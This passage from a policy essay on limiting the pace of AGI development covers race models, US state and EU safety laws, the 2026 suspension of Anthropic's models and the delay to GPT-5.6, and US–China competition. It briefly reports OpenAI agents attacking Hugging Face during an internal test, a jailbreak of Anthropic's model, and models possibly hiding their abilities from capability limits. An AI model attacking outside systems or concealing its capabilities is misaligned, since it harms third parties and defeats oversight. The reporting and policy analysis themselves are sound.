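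In this model, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, the firms expect to gain from AGI, and cutting their resources makes it more dangerous. Above that number, they expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, and cutting their resources makes it safer.

A small invented example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Being first is worth 100 to a firm, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. A firm that spends a share *x* of its resources on speed has a probability of *x*/2 of causing a catastrophe if it wins, so a win is worth 100 − 100*x* on average. Winning also ends the race, and *U* is what the firm would expect from the race if it continued. The chance of winning at any moment is proportional to *x*, so the firm chooses *x* to maximise

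*x* × (100 − 100*x* − *U*),

which gives

*x* = (100 − *U*) / 200.

A firm with good prospects therefore hurries less, because it gives up more by ending the race early with a dangerous system. A firm with poor prospects hurries more. With a discount rate of 5% a year, and a 10% yearly rate of success for a firm that spends everything on speed, the example gives these results:

| Firms | *U* for each firm | Risk with half the resources | Risk with full resources | Risk with double the resources |
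|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20.7% | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 11 | 23.2% | 22.4% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | −15 | 28.1% | 28.7% | 29.0% |

The risk is the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody builds it. Cutting resources delays both the prize and the danger, which moves *U* towards zero. With two firms, this makes their prospects worse and they take less care, while with six it makes their prospects less bad and they take more care.

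The changes from left to right in the table are small, so they are a weak argument against limiting computing power in an industry with several serious competitors. The example also assumes that risk depends on the share spent on safety, not on the length of the delay. If safety researchers keep learning during the delay, as in Gan's model, a cap could reduce the danger even where the table shows an increase. A government can avoid most of the problem by limiting the share spent on capability instead of the total.

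### Fewer developers

The number of firms makes a larger difference in the example. Splitting one firm with double the resources into two equal firms raises the risk from 15.5% to 22.4%. Each of the two has a smaller chance of winning and less reason to wait, and could also suffer a catastrophe caused by the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find more generally that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

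Under Gan's formula, too, even a merger of two out of three developers would leave most of the pressure to race in place. The cut in hazard that a racing developer would require before accepting a month of delay falls from 8.25% with three developers to 5% with two and 0.25% with one.

Governments could reduce the number of developers by permitting mergers or by licensing only a few companies. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The support would do little good unless the limits worked, because extra resources make a crowded race riskier in the model.

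Plan A, by contrast, proposes that several companies have similar capabilities. The two positions are compatible if a speed limit is already in force, because then a rival can't force anyone to hurry. Without a limit, keeping several companies level would make the race tighter.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead companies either to rush a release or to delay it so that they can learn from a rival's mistakes. Companies are more likely to release too early when being first is valuable, and when their technologies are so similar that they are likely to fail in the same way. Frontier models resemble one another closely, so early release is the greater worry in AI.

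If only one developer remained, it would have no domestic rival, but it would still not account for most of the harm to outsiders, and a foreign competitor might still make it hurry. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* concludes that merging Western projects would reduce racing between them but that the effect on the race with China is unclear. A single project might also be easier to protect against theft, though it would no longer compete with other Western companies to be the safest.

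### Public money and public projects

Subsidies for safety research would let a developer be more careful without giving up speed. But they would not reduce the value of a lead, and Gan found that developers use part of any gain in safety to go faster. A government could get more from its money by paying only companies that also accept a limit, or by funding researchers who publish their results.

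A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in some circumstances, such a project can encourage private competitors to take more care. Switzerland is now pursuing a similar model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy.

In the invented example, those circumstances might arise if a perfectly safe public project joined the race and spent as much as a private firm that devotes half its resources to speed. A private firm would lose nothing if the project won, which is better than the −15 that each of six firms expects from the race. Their better prospects would make the firms slightly more careful, so the risk if one of them won would fall from 28.7% to 28.1%. The overall risk would fall further, to 24.5%, because the public project might win.

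With only two private firms, the public project takes away part of a race that they expected to profit from, so they hurry more. The risk if one of them wins rises from 22.4% to 23.2%, though the overall risk still falls to 15.0%. Even these two firms would become more careful if the public project shared its gains with the losers and each could expect more than about 11.

The benefit of a single government AGI project depends on the project staying cautious. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a complete US government takeover of AGI development. It recommends that the project keep assessing whether it can control systems smarter than people, remain able to abandon rapid development if the evidence is bad, and report at regular intervals and whenever its computing power passes set thresholds. Without such rules, a public project under orders to beat a foreign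 rival could simply join the race with a larger budget.

### The measures compared

The table assumes that the government applies each measure to every domestic developer and does so competently.

| Measure | Effect on speed | Effect on safety | How easily developers could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Slight, because training continues | Good for dangers that tests can detect | Fairly easily, by using dangerous models internally |
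| Safety case with a cap on risk | Very large if strict, slight if lenient | Very good if assessors judge the risk well | Fairly easily, if assessors accept weak arguments |
| Limit on perplexity alone | Large for the first stage of training, none for reinforcement learning | Doubtful, and possibly harmful | Easily |
| Limit on several measures of capability | None below the limit, very large at it | Good if better monitoring is the condition for raising it | With difficulty, unless models hide their abilities |
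| Cap on total computing power | Large at first, then smaller as algorithms improve | Usually good, but developers may cut safety work | With difficulty for large training runs |
| Cap on the share for capability research | Large if the cap keeps falling | Good, because it frees computing power for safety | Fairly easily, by relabelling research |
| Fewer developers | Moderate with two left, large with one | Good, unless foreign competition takes over | With difficulty |
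| Public money for safety research | None, or a slight increase | Good, but partly offset by faster development | Fairly easily, by relabelling research |
| Cautious public project | Slows rivals in a crowded race, may hurry them otherwise | Good if the project stays cautious | Does not apply, since it binds no private developer |

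## What have governments done so far?

By early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China limited how fast a company could develop AI. The laws in force mostly require developers to explain their precautions and report accidents. American officials did hold back two companies' newest models that summer, but only for a few weeks, and both companies could keep building better ones in the meantime.

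### Safety laws in the American states

California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers in September 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
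- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

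New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The table compares the two with the European Union's AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
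| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53, compared with up to $1.5 billion in Europe. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own framework and change it later, as long as it publishes the reasons. The state can punish a developer for violating its framework, but not for making weak commitments in it.

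California's duty to report on internal use is more valuable, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But the attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Otherwise, the attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

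Legislatures in both states had first passed stricter bills. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Hochul signed it in return for amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban.

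Illinois has since enacted its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants these three states and others to pass similar laws, which Congress could later adopt for the whole country, according to 高's (2026) article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. That plan would spread safety rules but would not limit how fast AI is developed, since none of the three laws does.

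### Europe and China

The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model to run its own tests, and to order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

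This standing power is stronger than any that an American agency has over frontier models, but it applies only to what companies offer in Europe. A developer that lost access to the European market could keep training models elsewhere.

EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They left the dates unchanged for the requirements on the most capable models, which France and Germany had earlier lobbied successfully to weaken. The British think tank Chatham House describes a broader retreat in Europe from safety towards "competitiveness", driven by pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash.

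Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules can delay a launch, but they mostly govern what content the systems may produce, and they exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the public.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training, which current rules do not. The agency did not announce a law or a limit on the pace of AI development.

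### The federal order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

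The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
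4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

The whole process is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

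Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking in a letter how much the industry had influenced it (Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the tests are.

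高 reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose makers keep the trained model to themselves, and leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June supports her view.

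### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out any mandatory licence under the new framework, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its older models available.

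The order gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

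Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The Commerce Department's legal tool was an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this was a doubtful use of export law:

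- The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.
- Showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable sees the model's answers and never the model itself.
- The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to technology is not a release.

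Officials could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The essay compares this with working out a program's source code from the finished program, which is also possible but doesn't count as a release under the rules. A private company sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, 18 days after they began, so the courts may never settle the question. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

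### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that officials had found GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

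The officials cited no law requiring OpenAI to agree. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the limited release voluntary and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in an afternoon. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

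The limited release began on 26 June. The administration approved a general launch on 7 July after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The public got the model on 9 July, a delay of about two weeks.

### Why the delays did little to slow the race

Each intervention restrained one company and left its rivals free. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, stayed on sale throughout Anthropic's suspension, and selected partners were already using GPT-5.6 before Fable returned. Anthropic's best models were then back on the market for eight days before OpenAI's reached the public. For the restrained company, this is much like unilateral restraint, except that it had little choice. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration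 was making major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through rules that apply equally to everyone.

Neither intervention stopped companies from training new models. The ban on foreign employees using Anthropic's two best systems may have hampered the company's research. But switching the models off for customers freed computing power that Anthropic could have used for research.

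The review of GPT-5.6 did not prevent a dangerous accident either. Four days after officials cleared the model for the public, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Nolan reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the newly released versions, and on a stronger prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents in the test may not have had the same safeguards as the public version, and a review of releases would not have covered the prototype.

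### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered stronger measures but had passed none by early December. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

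That day, while Trump hosted technology executives to agree the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent. This is a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz blocked it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main parts:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
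- Frontier developers would put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

The bill would have made pre-release access compulsory, but its ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is twice as long as California's.

Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He is working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner's bill might still have passed if it had gone to a vote. Warner said every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, and the Republican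 Josh Hawley that day endorsed mandatory testing of models before deployment.

If the bill had passed, it would have delayed releases more than it slowed progress, because the gap between one model and the next stays the same if every model reaches customers 45 days late. Amodei's waiting period before a model may help with AI research would instead delay the start of each generation, so the delays would add up.

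Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of the "precursor" traits the bill lists, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

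The definition of a precursor is crucial. Nobody can be sure before training a model that it will be superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would often take effect too late. But a broad definition of precursors may forbid systems that millions of people already use safely, as Reason's headline suggests the bill would, and developers can evade a narrow one by training models that fall just outside it.

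The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

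### Official help for going faster

Governments have also promoted AI development. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring AI companies to share safety test results, and his administration later eased environmental approval for data centres. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* called for removing regulations that hold AI back, though it also included some safety work, such as government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

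Chinese policy also promotes AI. A State Council plan from August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of a new generation of AI devices and agents by 2027. Chatham House expected Chinese investment in AI to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, while reported private investment in the United States reached $110 billion.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, a defeat Semafor attributes to opposition among Republicans. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and considered using federal grants to press states to drop them, according to 高. The administration also created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government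 Review of AI Models*. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

Overriding the laws in California, New York and Illinois would do little to speed up AI development today, because those laws don't slow it. It would matter more after a serious accident. If Congress had barred the states from regulating AI and then failed to agree on rules of its own, no American legislature could impose a limit quickly.

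### Will and capacity

The suspension of Fable shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, even on a weak legal basis. But for most of 2026, its leaders did not want lasting measures. Asked in September why technology leaders should regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The House speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Kessler, whose bureau had suspended Anthropic's models, told Congress he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

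Opinion in Washington has moved, though. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Amodei's proposals as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Within days, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market, and by September senators were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models.

Holding back a finished product is also much easier than controlling the pace of development. To set a common pace, officials would need to know what each company is training, judge how dangerous it is and have clear authority to stop it. Export law gives them some control over who gets a model but little over how a company builds the next one. Chatham House writes that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently and rely on developers to grant access voluntarily or report on themselves. They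 also struggle to hire people who know as much as the industry does.

The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while estimates put the largest data centre companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, or about $1.4 billion a day. Regulators don't need to match that spending, because an inspector can test a model on the developer's own computers and doesn't need to build a rival one. A few hundred specialists with a legal right to enter developers' premises would be a large improvement on what any government has now, and would cost far less than a data centre.

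Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. If Congress waited for a catastrophe, it would have to define the limit, hire the inspectors and settle their legal powers during the emergency.

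## Would limits in one country hand the lead to another?

An American limit on the speed of AI development would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. The United States as a whole would be restraining itself unilaterally, with the weaknesses described in premise 3.

Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China comes to dominate it (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more fully in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of months could settle who gets it. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same objection in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", published in The Free Press in March 2026. Its subtitle says the government may be tempted to put brakes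 on AI, but "our enemies won't".

Amodei's September essay revived the argument. Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, observed that companies were buying computing power as fast as ever while they talked about pausing, and called this "the real variable to watch". Purchases of computing power would also be a good test of whether a government was keeping a promise of restraint.

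### What a lead is worth

The economics blog Noahpinion explains how a lead in AI might matter in a war. If the best AI models could hack anything that weaker models defend, a country with a big lead could wipe out its rival's bank accounts, and the rival would have no equivalent of a nuclear deterrent. But if AI helps defenders more, by finding and fixing software flaws first, cyberwarfare will matter less than it does now.

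Others doubt that any lead would be decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a state could take to protect its nuclear weapons.

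A limit can still be in America's interest if a lead matters a great deal. Suppose that a limit lowers the risk of extinction by *d* and raises the chance of Chinese domination by *q*, and that domination would be a fraction *k* as bad for Americans as extinction. Leaving aside the ordinary costs of delay, the limit is worthwhile if

*d* > *k* × *q*.

If domination is a tenth as bad as extinction, a limit that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of domination by more than one point. If domination is half as bad, that threshold falls to 0.2 points. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about limits because they differ on how bad Chinese domination would be or how much a delay would help China.

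### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Both figures are based on released models, so the gap between companies' internal models could be larger or smaller.

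The table shows how various American measures would affect a lead of three or seven months if Chinese developers continued at full speed. The 60-day and 90-day waits are the ends of the range Amodei suggested.

| American measure | Delay | Result if the lead is 3 months | Result if the lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that use up 2% of computing power | 5 days | US nearly 3 months ahead | US nearly 7 months ahead |
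| One 60-day wait | 2 months | US 1 month ahead | US 5 months ahead |
| One 90-day wait | 3 months | Level | US 4 months ahead |
| Three 90-day waits | 9 months | China 6 months ahead | China 2 months ahead |
| One-year pause | 12 months | China 9 months ahead | China 5 months ahead |

The 2% in the top row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would cost developers 1% to 2%. It also estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, losing 2% of it sets a developer back about five days. The objection that limits would hand the lead to a rival country is therefore very weak against safety rules, though it is strong against a long pause by one country alone.

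China would probably catch up more slowly than the table shows. Chinese developers learn from American research and can train systems on American models' answers. If they had nothing new to copy, they would slow down too. If their speed fell by half while the Americans waited, each delay would use up only half as much of the lead.

The United States could also try to lengthen its lead by selling China fewer advanced chips and guarding its models better against theft. Asia Society points out that the lead shrank while Washington was tightening its chip controls. It might have shrunk even faster without them, so this doesn't prove the controls failed.

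Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large lead partly so that it could slow down to work on safety if it had to. By his argument, a country that treats its rival as a reason never to slow down gets no extra safety from being ahead.

*Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that rivalry with China largely explains the race among American companies. He concludes that controlling the companies would first require an agreement with China. But the companies also have their own reasons to race. Cowen, drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, writes that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. A rule binding all the American companies would ease that rivalry even without an agreement with China.

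### The national share of the harm

A government that considers only its own citizens also ignores harm to people elsewhere. The United States has about 342 million people, or 4% of the world's population. A 1% risk of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths among Americans and nearly 79 million among everyone else.

Even the American share of the loss is more than twice the number of Americans who have died in all the country's wars. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US departments use, it comes to $34 trillion, or about a year of the country's output. A government that cared only about Americans would still have good reason to limit a risk of that size.

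But it would not limit the risk enough. Suppose going faster for a year is worth $1 trillion to the world, including $400 billion to Americans, of which $50 billion goes to the company that speeds up. The next table values every life at $1 million and the company at $1.75 trillion, as in the earlier worked example.

| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted if everyone dies | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
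|---|---|---|---|
| The company, for itself | $50 billion | $1.75 trillion | 1 in 35 |
| The US government, for Americans | $400 billion | $342 trillion | 1 in 855 |
| Someone who counts everyone equally | $1 trillion | $8,200 trillion | 1 in 8,200 |

The government is 24 times as strict as the company, but it still accepts nearly ten times as much risk as would be best for the world, because in this example Americans get 40% of the gain and make up 4% of the people at risk. If the gains were spread as evenly as the risk, the government's limit would also be best for the world. A binding commitment to share the benefits of AI with other countries would make the government more careful, because Americans would gain less from each risk it took.

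The table assumes that the government can prevent the whole risk by forbidding a development step. If a Chinese developer would take the same step a few months later, an American limit prevents much less harm, which weakens the national case for it.

The law professor Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, thinks people make too much of this problem. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, notes that nobody wanted the United States to postpone its Clean Air Act until China passed one, because cleaner air benefits Americans whatever China does. The same is true of rules that stop American AI systems from defrauding or hacking Americans. Sunstein wants a new commission to deal with serious domestic risks, provided its rules do not stifle useful innovation or endanger US interests.

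His argument is convincing for ordinary harms. But as Matt Reardon replied in a comment on the essay, the current dispute is mostly about rules strict enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could begin in any country, and the same rules would restrict the work that might give a country its lead.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have dealt with a global danger before. In the 1970s chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut production worldwide.

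In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the protocol's cuts were worth to Americans, mainly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated what would happen if only the United States made the cuts. The amounts are in 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| US makes the cuts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
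| All members make the cuts | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |

The United States had much to gain from cutting its own production alone, and more to gain from the treaty. It could get 38% of the benefit by itself, so it had a reason to make the cuts regardless of what other countries did and a further reason to persuade them to join.

The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. They gave poorer members ten more years to comply and later gave them money to help. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

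The comparison between CFCs and AI fails in three ways. Companies soon had substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that offers the same power. A country that gave up CFCs did not risk military defeat. Each tonne of CFCs the United States didn't produce did some good even if other countries kept producing them, whereas one uncontrolled AI system built anywhere might undo the benefit of restraint everywhere else.

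Cheating on the protocol was also easier to detect than an illegal training run would be, because a training run releases nothing that a monitoring station in a neighboring country could sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions then fell.

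The closest parallel with the Montreal Protocol is in trade. Its members refused to trade CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and governments that limited how fast they developed AI could likewise refuse to sell the most advanced AI chips to those that didn't. Only a few companies make these chips, nearly all of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. The threat of losing access would be a strong incentive for a country that can't make its own chips, but a weaker one for China, which is learning to make them.

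### When the state behind takes more risk

If an American limit let China catch up, whether the race became more dangerous would depend on how much the two sides fear each other and how capable the one behind already is, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022).

In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. At any time, a state may use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that ruins both sides. Both states learn over time, and a state that learns enough can use the technology without danger.

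A simplified example with invented numbers shows the choice facing the state that is behind. A disaster that hits both states counts as a loss of 100. If the leader finishes the race carefully, there is a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance that the trailing state is defeated. If the trailing state ends the race with a rushed system, there is a 50% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that it wins.

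- If defeat is a loss of 30, leaving the race to the leader costs the laggard 33.5 on average and rushing costs it 50, so it holds back.
- If defeat is a loss of 60, leaving the race to the leader costs 62, so the laggard rushes.
- If its system is so crude that rushing leads to disaster 80% of the time, it holds back in both cases.

A laggard that catches up can build an equally powerful system with more knowledge of how to make it safe, so it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues define *e* as the loss from defeat as a fraction of the loss from disaster, and *P* as the chance that the laggard's early technology settles the race in a given period. They prove that a race with a gap is more dangerous than a close one when *e* × *P* is above a certain threshold, and that a close race is at least as dangerous when it is below. The proof covers technologies that are fairly safe when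 a state uses them cautiously and moderately dangerous when it rushes.

China may well be a capable laggard, since its AI models are only months behind. If it also greatly feared losing, letting it catch up could make it more careful. But Stafford and colleagues' model takes the speed of research as given and doesn't include speed limits, so it can't show that an American slowdown would have this effect. They warn against deliberately widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest reducing hostility first, because in their model less hostility never increases the danger.

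In the model, safety research that only partly reduces the risk can also lead both states to use a technology before they have fully mastered it, when they would otherwise have held back. In one example, states use their most powerful technology at every stage if a rushed attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, but neither uses it before fully mastering it if the chance is above about 20%.

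### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might persuade its rival to stop racing by sharing some of what it learns. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so.

In this model, two states do research that brings everyday benefits and may at any point lead to transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner gains and the loser suffers. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. The proposed deal works as follows:

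1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same.
3. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

If the laggard stops racing in exchange for the leader's knowledge, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. Paying the laggard to stop might not work, because it would fall further behind until the leader had no reason to keep paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start again.

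So sometimes the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The next table uses one of Stafford and Trager's examples, in which each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The middle column follows from their assumptions about how fast the two sides make discoveries.

| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Its chance of winning an open race | Can the two make a deal? |
|---|---|---|
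| 1 | 35% | No, the laggard would rather race |
| 2 | 24% | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No, the leader would rather race |

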